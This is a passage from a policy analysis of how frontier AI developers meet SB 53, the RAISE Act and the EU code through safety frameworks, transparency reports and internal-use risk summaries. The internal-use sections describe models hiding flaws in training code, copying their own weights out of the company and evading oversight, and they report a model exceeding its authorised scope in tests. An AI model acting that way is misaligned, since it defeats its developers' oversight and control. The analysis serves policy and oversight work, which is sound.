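Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a compliance document separate from their voluntary safety policy. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, the first such plan from a major developer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic said it would use this framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulation. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considers best practice, even where that exceeds or differs from legal requirements.

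The compliance framework covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, AI sabotage, and loss of control over AI. It also describes capability tiers, mitigations, model weight protection and incident response. Anthropic did not mention harmful manipulation in the announcement, but as a signatory of the EU code it must also assess that risk.

OpenAI's arrangement is similar. OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect, and did not say in the announcement which document had served as its California framework until then. The older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

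OpenAI's two documents cover different dangers. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three capability areas, and Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. The Frontier Governance Framework covers manipulation again, presumably because the EU code requires signatories to examine it. But OpenAI sets no tiers for it and calls its approach "exploratory", adding that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Measure 4.1 of the code requires tiers for harmful manipulation, so the AI Office has reason to ask whether the full framework contains them. The public document also does not link particular safeguards to particular tiers or forecast when models will reach the next tier.

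OpenAI also made its most important recent decision about a dangerous capability under its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework. On 1 September 2026, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached that framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools, Astra can find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of strongly defended systems and work out how to attack them without constant human direction. That description closely resembles Tier 3 for cyber offence in OpenAI's compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework. An outsider can infer that Astra reached that tier too, but only by matching the two documents' definitions.

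Information on Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI is thinner. METR names one policy for each company, but compiled its list while Anthropic's policy was still at version 2.2, before February 2026. It is unclear from the list whether any of the three has since written a separate document for SB 53. Their positions under the EU code differ, as the European Commission's list of signatories shows:

| Developer | Voluntary policy | Separate compliance document | EU safety chapter |
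|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework | Signed |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Unclear | Signed, by Google |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Unclear | Not signed |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Unclear | Signed |

Google and xAI have committed to the EU code's tiers, forecasts and acceptance criteria, while Meta does not have to organise its framework around them. In California and New York, all three companies would have to address the same ten matters for any model above the compute threshold.

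Keeping two documents lets a company experiment in its voluntary policy without risking a penalty each time it falls short, though its most ambitious promises may then lie outside the duty to comply. But both state laws forbid a developer from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company could break the law by claiming to follow its voluntary policy while knowingly ignoring it.

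OpenAI also writes that its Frontier Governance Framework and Preparedness Framework together describe its practices, and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of its governance. An attorney general might argue that this makes part of the Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy, part of the statutory framework. OpenAI could reply that it named only the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law. That reply seems stronger than the attorney general's argument for everything except the appendix.

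### Reviewing and changing a framework

All three regimes require a yearly review, but they ask for different things:

| | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| When the company reviews | At least once a year | Every 12 months after placing the model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework or its adherence to it is materially undermined |
| What it examines | Left to the company | Whether the framework suits its models now and over the next 12 months; any failures to follow it, and why they happened |
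| What it does after a change | Publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | Records what changed and why in a changelog, with a version number and date, and gives the AI Office access within five business days |

The EU code's examples of events that should trigger an early review include a serious incident or near miss, even one involving another company's similar model, and safeguards that have become much less effective. A company that finds it might fail to follow its framework in future must write a plan to correct the problem. The state laws do not require a company to look for its own failures. In its framework, OpenAI accordingly promises a plan to correct any failures "for the EU Code of Practice" but makes no equivalent promise for California.

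The state rule makes more information public, because anyone can read the new framework and the reasons for the change. But neither statute defines a "material" modification, so a company can make changes it considers minor without explaining them. The laws also don't require a good justification or approval from outside the company.

The 30-day period could also let a developer raise a threshold on 1 June, release a model under it on 2 June, and publish the change at the end of the month. Until then, outsiders would judge the model by the old framework. The law requires a company to publish its framework and comply with it, so it is unclear whether an unpublished version could already replace the published one, and a cautious company would publish the change before releasing the model.

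Separate compliance documents make the 30-day rule harder to apply. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* added that the company now required a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which uses roughly 20 percent more computation. These are large changes in safety practice, but the 30-day rule covers them only if they materially change the Frontier Governance Framework.

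### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic withdrew a major commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect, the clearest case of a developer doing so. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels, which paired levels of capability with the safeguards each would require. As GovAI describes it, the company committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level before adequate safeguards were ready. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0, a complete rewrite without that pledge (Anthropic, 2026). The new policy relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out detailed safety goals, and on Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all the company's deployed models.

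Anthropic argued mainly that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might become less safe (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost reported that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The argument is plausible for a company whose rivals would take its place at the frontier. But Anthropic could have foreseen competition when it made the pledge, and a pledge to pause is meant to bind a company when pausing would hurt its business. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

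If the Responsible Scaling Policy had been Anthropic's framework under SB 53, removing the pledge would almost certainly have been a material modification. Anthropic would still have complied with the update rule, because it published the new policy and its reasons on the same day. The state could have objected to false statements in the explanation, but not to the decision. Anthropic could then have continued training where the old policy required a pause, without breaching its framework.

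Anthropic had moved its legal commitments to the Frontier Compliance Framework two months earlier, so the change to the voluntary policy did not trigger the 30-day rule unless it also required a material change to the compliance document. When Anthropic introduced that document in December, it wrote that under SB 53 companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". Anthropic announced the February change openly, which is consistent with that statement. The change also shows that a company can still drop a safety commitment in public, and that the law may not protect the commitments the company regards as best practice.

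Anthropic has continued to revise the policy. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company may pause when it considers this appropriate, but does not oblige it to. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records version 3.4 on 8 July, the fifth version in less than five months. A yearly review would have been too slow to follow these changes, so outsiders depend on the company's changelog and its published comparisons of old and new text.

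The EU code may still hold Anthropic to part of what it dropped. As a signatory, the company has committed under Measure 4.2 to proceed with a model only if it finds the systemic risks "stemming from the model" acceptable. The argument that a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead is about risks from other companies' models, so it does not appear to meet that test. Anthropic still writes the criteria for acceptable risk, but it has to justify them to the AI Office.

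## Reporting test results when a model is released

A safety framework sets out a company's plans, but when the company releases a model, it must also report its test results. In California and New York, it publishes them in a transparency report on its website. A signatory of the EU code gives the AI Office a much longer and mostly confidential document, the Model Report.

### The state transparency report

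Section 22757.12(c) in California and section 1421(3) in New York describe the report in almost identical words. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish:

- its website address;
- a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

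A company could fit these disclosures on half a page. None of them concerns danger, so a smaller frontier developer can release one of the world's most capable models without telling the public whether it tested the model for dangerous abilities.

A large frontier developer must also summarise:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its safety framework;
- the results of those assessments;
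- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
- other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for this model.

The framework therefore largely determines what the report contains. A company that commits to ten tests in its framework has more results to summarise than one that commits to two. The summaries also concern only catastrophic risk, so a developer can leave out its tests of political manipulation, even if it ran them for the EU.

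Neither law sets a minimum length or requires test scores. A developer might write only that its model stayed below the company's threshold for biological weapons, and readers could not tell whether it was far below or just below. New York's requirement for detail applies to the framework, not to this report. In AGORA's text, SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed industry best practice in their reports. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act does not include that encouragement.

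Developers can put the required information in a system card, but the card must contain every item. On a strict reading, a 200-page card with excellent test results but no list of supported languages would not comply.

Both laws also let a developer redact a published report where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so a prosecutor could later compare the two versions.

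### The EU Model Report

Under Measure 7.2 of the EU code, a signatory must use its Model Report to justify in detail its conclusion that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to proceed with the model.

A company might find that its model could help a novice make a pathogen, but release it because a filter blocks almost all such requests and customers cannot train the model further. The company would have to explain how well the filter works and how large a safety margin it left. It would also have to tell the AI Office that its justification for releasing the model would no longer hold if it let customers train the model further.

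Under Measure 7.3 of the EU code, a company must report all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, together with the tasks, the scoring method and, where possible, a comparison with human performance. It must also describe its "elicitation", the work it did to bring out the model's full abilities, for example by giving it better instructions, more computing time or extra tools. A low score means little if the testers put little effort into this. The report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, which lets the AI Office see how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

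For each relevant test, the company must supply at least five random samples of what the testers entered and what the model produced. Random selection stops a company from choosing its most reassuring examples. But five samples can easily miss a rare failure. If a model behaves dangerously in a proportion p of its runs, the chance that n random samples include at least one such run is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

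If a model behaves dangerously in 10 percent of runs, five random samples have a 41 percent chance of including an example, and the AI Office would need 29 samples for a 95 percent chance. If the model does so in 1 percent of runs, five samples have only about a 5 percent chance of including an example. The samples are therefore more useful for checking whether a test was sensible than for estimating how often a model misbehaves. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the company must include any run that materially affects its understanding of a risk, even if that run wasn't randomly selected.

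Much of the remaining material would be commercially sensitive. Under Measure 7.1, the company describes the model's architecture, training method and data, its expected uses, and the versions it will offer. It also supplies the principles it wants the model to follow and the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any user input. Under Measure 7.3, the company describes its safeguards and their limitations. It also explains how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months, how future versions may differ, and what new safeguards it will add. Measure 7.4 covers reports from external evaluators.

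Under Measure 7.5, a signatory must tell the AI Office about discoveries that could change the risks from AI more widely. One example is a technique that makes it much easier to spread a training run over many locations. Officials who monitor only large data centres would want to know about such a technique before other developers copied it. Another example is a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. This matters because some safeguards depend on reading that reasoning.

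The company can reduce this work by referring to documents it has already filed. It can also write one report for several models if it could not explain its safety work on one model without referring to the others. Small and medium-sized companies may include less detail. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The public sees at most a summary.

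Signatories of the code's transparency chapter must also have separate documentation of the model ready when they place it on the market, according to *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial web edition of the code by one of its drafters. They give this documentation to the AI Office only on request, and must normally respond within 14 days to requests from businesses that build on the model.

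### Release without official approval

In California and New York, a developer must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys the model. No official has to read the report before deployment. A large developer must also have its New York disclosure statement on file before deployment, but that statement contains no test results.

Signatories to the EU code must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market. They can submit it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that they are acting in good faith and they file an interim report without delay. The interim report needs to include only the reasons for going ahead (Measure 7.2) and any wider discoveries (Measure 7.5). The AI Office could therefore have the company's conclusion but not the full test results behind it for the first three weeks after a release.

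Under Measure 1.2, the company must still complete a full risk assessment before placing the model on the market, so the extra 15 days are for writing up the results. Samwald and colleagues write that the extension is meant "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model".

One argument for releasing models without approval is that nobody has agreed on what tests a model should have to pass. Regulators judge new medicines by methods refined over decades, but according to the code's recitals, the best ways of assessing AI models are still developing. An official who had to approve a model would need to invent a standard or adopt the developer's. Staffing is another obstacle, because New York's DIGIT is still hiring, and such a small office would either delay releases or approve models without reading their files carefully.

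Approval could also weaken a developer's responsibility, since a company whose model caused harm could reply that the government had cleared it. Delays do harm too. A hospital waiting for a model that finds flaws in its software remains exposed, possibly to attackers who already use another model. When the duties began, the European Commission promised to work closely with signatories so that models could reach the EU market "without delay".

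The main counterargument is that the company assesses its own model when it has the most to gain from a favourable result. CSET warned that commercial interests could easily get in the way of caution, though it saw some protection in the code's requirement to define acceptable risk in advance. Without that requirement, a company could relax its standard just before a launch. The protection is limited because a company can still revise its framework, provided it explains the change to the AI Office.

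It also matters whether the developer can withdraw the model. If officials find an error in the tests of a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can tighten its filters or switch the model off within hours. If the developer has released the weights for download, a recall under Measure 4.2 would achieve little, because copies would remain on other people's computers whatever the AI Office decided.

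The case for a waiting period is much stronger for open-weight models than for models behind a company's own interface, because releasing weights is irreversible. Even two weeks would let officials read the test results before the release, without requiring them to approve anything. None of the three regimes includes such a period. The code comes closest in Measure 5.1, which lists initially withholding the weights from download as an example of a safeguard, but the company decides whether to use it.

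### Deployment and staged releases

Making a model available to a third party counts as deployment under both state laws, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer can therefore give an unreleased model to a testing organisation, or to a contractor that helps train it, without publishing a transparency report.

Companies increasingly release powerful models to a few customers before everyone else. Such a release can trigger the reporting requirements of SB 53 and the RAISE Act even if the developer calls it a "preview", because neither law requires a minimum number of users or a public launch. Whether it does depends on the purpose of the access. It is unclear whose purpose counts if the customer's and the developer's differ, for example if a bank wants to search its own software for flaws while the developer mainly wants to learn how the model behaves.

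This problem arose in 2026, when Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations. An organisation that used the model to secure its own systems was using it in the ordinary sense, even if it also sent Anthropic feedback, so California's report would have been due when that access began. An organisation that received the model only to test it for dangerous behaviour would fall within the exception.

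OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a simpler case. The company began giving selected organisations access on 3 September 2026 and planned to open the model to paying ChatGPT users within days. If the first organisations could use Astra for their own work, the California report was due by 3 September, even though subscribers would get access later. The RAISE Act was not yet in force for either release, but it would require a report for a substantially modified version OpenAI deployed after 1 January 2027.

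The EU deadline depends on where the customers are. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges. A free preview for one German manufacturer would probably count. If a company limited its preview to American organisations, the Model Report would not be due until the first EU customer gained access, perhaps months after the California report.

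The release date also affects how strictly the AI Office treats a signatory. The European Commission promised that, until August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Mythos Preview came out during that period, and Astra came out about a month after it ended.

Staged releases also create a problem when access widens. Suppose a company publishes a transparency report for a preview with 50 vetted customers, then opens the same model to the public six months later. The state laws probably do not require a second report, because the model is no longer new and the company has not modified it. The public would have to rely on a risk assessment based on use by 50 trustworthy customers. In the EU, limiting access to vetted users counts as a safeguard. If the company relied on that limit to justify the release, it would have to update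 the Model Report when it lifted the limit.

### Changes to a released model

California and New York require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but neither law defines the term. Large developers describe in their frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so outsiders may never learn how they decide.

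The developer first decides whether a new version is substantially modified, but its decision may not be final. The duty applies to substantially modified versions, and its wording doesn't refer to the developer's opinion. An attorney general could argue that a version which doubled its score on a cyberattack test was substantially modified, even if the company's framework counted only changes in the amount of training. The company would reply that legislators had told it to set the criterion. No court has decided this question.

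Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer's later work on a model counts as part of the same model, so two products with different names and version numbers can be one model if they came from the same large training run. The developer does not have to write a new Model Report, but Measure 7.6 requires it to update the existing report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risk.

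These grounds include changes outside the model itself. The differences are easiest to see in a few invented cases:

| Event after release | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Further training makes the model much better at cyberattacks | New report, very probably | Full risk assessment and updated report before the new version goes on the market |
| The company lets the model operate a computer, without further training | Unclear, because the model itself is the same | The same, if the new tool materially changes what the model can do |
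| Outside researchers find a reliable way around the safeguards | No new report | Updated report within a reasonable time, if the finding undermines the company's justification |
| A rival's very similar model contributes to a serious accident | No new report | The same, if the accident undermines the company's justification |
| The company corrects spelling mistakes in the model's French | No new report | No update |

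When a company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. But it has five business days after confirming the update internally to give the AI Office access to the report, and it can also ask for the 15-day delay. The AI Office may therefore receive the report after customers have started using the new version.

Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model has not changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk they have identified.

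### Similarly safe or safer models

The code reduces a company's duties for a model that is no more dangerous than one already on the market. Appendix 2 calls the older model a "safe reference model". The older model must have been through the full assessment, with its Model Report submitted to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the code was published on 10 July 2025. The company must also know enough about it to make a reliable comparison. The code assumes this for the company's own models, and for any other model if the company has all the information it would need for a full risk assessment, including the weights.

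The new model must then meet three conditions for the risk in question. First, the company must foresee no materially different way for harm to occur. Second, the model must score no higher than the reference model on suitable quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk. Third, the company must know of no other difference, such as a weaker safeguard, that could make the new model materially more dangerous.

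Suppose a company makes a cheaper version of its best model. The original scored 62, 48 and 71 percent on three benchmarks of biological knowledge, and the cheaper version scores 60, 47 and 72. The one-point rise on the third benchmark would probably not matter. If the cheaper version scored 85 on it instead, the company would need strong evidence that the improvement did not increase the risk. The comparison applies separately to each risk, so the cheaper model could still qualify for cyber offence after failing on biological weapons.

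If the model qualifies for a given risk, the company does not have to bring in external evaluators for that risk before release or give independent researchers free access to the model afterwards. It must still write a Model Report showing that the model meets the conditions. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

These rules make sense for smaller and cheaper versions of existing models, where full outside testing would add little. Their weak point is that a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having passed the code's assessment. A company may not use such a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable, but it does not have to do a full assessment to find out.

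A model that extends what AI can do should rarely qualify as similarly safe to an earlier model. OpenAI found that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so it could hardly claim that Astra was as safe for cyber offence as an earlier model that had stayed below that threshold. It might still claim similar safety for harmful manipulation, if the scores supported it.

### A release calendar

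In this example, a company with annual revenue above $500 million has signed the EU code and plans its first frontier model. It expects to use 1.1×10^26 operations and will release the model in California, New York and the EU on Monday, 1 March 2027. Business days in the calendar are all weekdays, including public holidays.

| Day | Date | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| −180 | 2 September 2026 | The company estimates its training compute and learns that the model will pass 10^25 operations | No duty yet |
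| −166 | 16 September 2026 | Last day to notify the Commission | Training begins, so California requires a published safety framework |
| −138 | 14 October 2026 | Last day to confirm the EU framework, four weeks after notification | |
| −131 | 21 October 2026 | Last day to give the AI Office the framework | |
| −59 | 1 January 2027 | | The RAISE Act takes effect; New York requires a published framework and a disclosure statement |
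| −35 to −10 | 25 January to 19 February 2027 | The company runs its main tests for 20 business days, then decides whether to proceed | The company summarises the same tests for its transparency report |
| 0 | 1 March 2027 | Model Report due, or an interim report if the AI Office accepts a delay | Transparency report due in both states |
| 21 | 22 March 2027 | Last day for a delayed Model Report | |
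| 184 | 1 September 2027 | First six-month update due, if the model is still among the company's most capable and no exception applies | No regular update; a new report only for a new or substantially modified model |

The notification comes early because the European Commission expects companies to estimate their compute before the main training run begins. The company gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains its method. If the company also argues that the model poses no systemic risk, it must still meet the duties for systemic-risk models while the Commission considers the argument.

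Early notification also makes the framework due earlier. In this calendar, the framework is due four weeks after notification, so the AI Office has it for more than four months before the launch. The AI Office would have far less time if the company learned late that its model would cross the threshold, for example because of unplanned further training.

The code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable testing period for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum, so a company could argue that a familiar test needs less time. Under Appendix 3.4, the period must also cover designing or adapting the tests and analysing the results, so a difficult new test might need much longer.

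If the company completed a full update before September, for instance because it released a stronger version in June, the six-month period would probably restart. The code doesn't specify whether a delayed first report also moves the next deadline, so a cautious company would count from the release.

### The two documents compared

A company covered by all three regimes will probably test its model once and write up the results twice, for its American report and for the EU's AI Office. CSET considers it unlikely that developers will train separate models for different jurisdictions, given the cost. The company will therefore already have most of what it gives the AI Office when it writes its American report, and it can choose how much of that material to publish in the report.

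| Subject | State transparency report from a large developer | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Anyone, on the company's website | AI Office |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal duties | Only what national security law requires |
| The model | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions | Architecture, training method and data, abilities, tendencies, versions, intended principles, system prompt |
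| Risks covered | Catastrophic risk | All systemic risks identified, including harmful manipulation |
| Risk assessment | Summary | Process, scenarios, assumptions, and estimates of probability and severity |
| Test results | Summary | All relevant results, with methods, scoring and elicitation |
| Raw evidence | None | At least five random samples per relevant test, and more on request |
| Decision to release | No separate explanation | Detailed justification, safety margins, and conditions under which it would fail |
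| Safeguards | Only as steps taken under the framework | All safety and security measures, including the limitations of the safety measures |
| External evaluators | Extent of their involvement | Available reports, the access they received, and reasons for choosing them or for having none |
| Future development | None | Plans for the next six months and expected changes in ability |
| Wider discoveries | None | Findings that materially change the risks from AI |

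## Reporting risks from models used inside the company

A transparency report or Model Report is due when a model reaches customers. By then the developer's own staff may have used the model for months, and some models never reach customers. California and New York therefore require large developers to report separately and confidentially on risks from internal use. The EU code requires no separate report, but its rules on frameworks and risk assessment also cover models used only inside the company.

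### Risks before release

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April.

During this period a model can have far more access than any customer would give it. It may change the company's code, start training runs and carry out experiments that shape its successor. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), staff also often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because unrestricted models are more useful for research.

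Harm could come from the model itself or from an employee. A model might hide a flaw in the code that trains the next model, or copy its own weights to a computer outside the company. An employee might use a version without safeguards to prepare a cyberattack.

Internal use is in some ways safer than release, because the company knows who its users are, can record everything they do and can switch the model off. But customers, journalists and independent researchers find many of the faults in released models, and none of them can examine an internal one. Kwon and Casper contrast this lack of outside scrutiny with American nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site, and with drug companies, which submit their trial protocols before testing begins.

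The period before release may also grow longer. Delaney and colleagues expect that companies may hold back models that speed up AI research, to avoid helping their competitors.

### Summaries every three months

Section 22757.12(d) in California and section 1422(2) in New York require a large frontier developer to send the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, a summary of "any assessment" of the catastrophic risk from its own use of frontier models.

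The two states differ on who sets the schedule. In California, the developer sets it and informs Cal OES in writing, according to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). Cal OES cannot refuse, although the Attorney General could argue in court that a gap of, say, 18 months was unreasonable. In New York, the developer requests a schedule, which applies only if DIGIT agrees. DIGIT could therefore accept a six-month schedule on condition that the developer also files whenever its staff start using a new model.

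If a company files every 91 days and starts using a model internally at a random point in that cycle, a six-week period of internal use has a 46 percent chance (42/91) of including a filing date. Kwon and Casper point out that neither law lists changes that require an earlier update. If a developer lets a model start its own training runs the day after filing, it could wait three months to report the change.

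Neither state defines "internal use". If a developer gives an unreleased model to an outside contractor for testing, the developer has not deployed the model, but the contractor's work may not count as internal use either. Risks from that access could then be missing from both the transparency report and the summary.

New York's territorial test is a further limit. An unreleased model that engineers build and use only in San Francisco would not meet it, but the model would probably be operating partly in New York if staff in an office there used it.

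### Whether the developer must assess the risk

Read literally, the two laws require developers only to summarise existing assessments. A developer that had made none would have nothing to send, and neither law expressly requires it to tell the state that it has made none.

Delaney and colleagues take a stricter view, writing that developers must produce internal-use risk reports describing their safeguards and the remaining risks. The three-month timetable gives this view some support, since legislators would be unlikely to set a schedule for documents that companies were free not to write. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how they assess, mitigate, and manage catastrophic risks", which suggests the reports may be optional. The committee was describing the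 bill as a whole, so the phrase does not settle what this clause means.

The safety framework is a firmer basis for a duty to assess. It must cover catastrophic risk from internal use and how the developer reviews a model before deciding to use it "extensively" inside the company, and the developer must follow it. If a developer commits in its framework to assess each new model before staff start using it, it has to do so and send the state a summary. A developer that skipped the assessment would breach its framework, and an attorney general could rely on that breach without having to prove that a summary was missing.

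It is unclear how little a company may commit to in its framework. It could, for example, describe an assessment method without committing to when it will use it. The word "extensively" is also unclear, since it could refer to the number of employees who use a model, the number of tasks the model performs or the importance of the systems it can access. New York's demand for detail leaves companies less room to be vague than California's wording does.

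OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its framework under California law, says the company's risk assessment covers the models it releases, but internal models only "in some cases", and then only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. It does not explain which cases. The statute mentions circumventing oversight as only one example of internal risk, so OpenAI's wording leaves out the risk that an employee misuses a model. Elsewhere, the framework describes screening staff and monitoring for unusual activity. Those are ways of managing the risk of misuse, but the law also requires OpenAI to describe how it assesses that risk.

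### What a useful summary would contain

Neither state prescribes the contents of a summary or requires the test data behind it. Delaney and colleagues suggest a standard that would suit all three regimes, organised like a criminal investigation:

| | The model misbehaves | An employee misuses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Its ability to write software, do AI research and conceal its reasoning | How much more it helps than public models do; how easily users can bypass its safeguards |
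| Motive | Its behaviour in tests that tempt it to break rules; misbehaviour the company has observed | Staff vetting; records of security violations |
| Opportunity | The systems it can reach; how the company monitors it | How many people have access at each level; logging of their use |

Harm requires all three, so a company could concede that its model is able to sabotage a training run but argue that the risk is low because the model cannot change the training code. That argument fails once someone gives the model permission to edit the code. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, regardless of when the next scheduled report is due.

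Their standard goes beyond what either state requires. New York could require parts of it, because section 1429 of the New York State Senate text lets DIGIT consider additional reporting requirements. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power over these summaries.

### Internal use under the EU code

The EU code does not require a quarterly filing. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory's safety framework must take account of the models it is developing and using, as well as those it sells. Delaney and colleagues note that the code's glossary defines "use" to include a signatory's own use of a model, and that signatories must consider a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

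The lighter tests in Measure 1.2 also apply before release. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example of how this could work, in which a company would test a model before giving more teams access, connecting it to new tools or using it to run significant internal operations. Because these tests are tied to changes that make internal use more dangerous, one could take place weeks before a quarterly summary was due.

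The ban in Measure 4.2 on proceeding with unacceptable risks applies to internal use too.

The weakness of the EU approach is that the AI Office receives few results before a model is released. It sees the framework, which describes the company's procedures, but the Model Report is due only when the model goes on the market. That report must describe how the company has used the model, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. The code also requires signatories to keep records of their key decisions on systemic risk and produce them on request (Measure 10.1). Officials could ask for the record of a decision to start using a model internally, but only if they knew the model existed.

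It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that never goes on the market. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act applies once a company builds a general-purpose model into a system and puts that system into service, even if only its own staff use it. But Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point, and Article 2(6) excludes models built and used solely for scientific research. A company that makes an unreleased model its everyday programming assistant therefore has a weaker case for being outside the Act than one that is still testing the model. If its staff use the model only in California, it can also argue that nothing has happened in the EU.

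The European Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, support wide coverage of models used inside the company. Under them, a model's life begins with its main pre-training run, and risk assessment must continue from then on. This clearly covers the early life of a model that the company later sells, but it is a weaker argument for covering a model that the company never sells.

### Two unreleased OpenAI models

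In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). On 6 October, the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by another unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

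The table assumes that both are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that OpenAI gave no outside customer access to either.

| Document | GPT-6.1 Astra | Mathematics model |
|---|---|---|
| California transparency report | Not due | Not due |
| California internal-use summary | Next scheduled filing, if OpenAI assessed catastrophic risk from internal use | The same |
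| New York internal-use summary | None in 2026; possible from 2027 if the model is still in use and has a link to the state | The same |
| EU safety framework | Already required; must take account of models in development and use | The same |
| EU Model Report | No new report; possibly an update to GPT-6 Astra's report | Not due before the model goes on the market |

Whether OpenAI had to submit a summary for GPT-6.1 Astra in California depends on the purpose of the tests. OpenAI could argue that they assessed the risk of a public release, not of internal use, so it had nothing to summarise. But a model that exceeds its authorisation first endangers the company running it, and employees had presumably given it tasks already. OpenAI has also said that it introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation for Astra before wider internal deployment. If GPT-6.1 Astra went through the same evaluation,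 and the evaluation addressed catastrophic risk, OpenAI would find it hard to deny that a summary was due. If summaries are due every three months from 1 January 2026, the next due dates after the September tests would be 1 October and 1 January, unless OpenAI had specified others.

In the EU, OpenAI's reporting duties largely depend on whether GPT-6.1 Astra came from the same pre-training run as GPT-6 Astra. If it did, the two count as one model, and OpenAI would have to update the existing Model Report only if the tests materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risks. The existing report should also have described in general terms how OpenAI expected later versions to differ, so the AI Office may have had some notice of GPT-6.1 Astra. If the model came from a separate run, no Model Report was due because OpenAI shelved the release. In either case, Measure 4.2 would require OpenAI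 to find the risks acceptable before continuing to develop or use the model, even if it decided not to release it.

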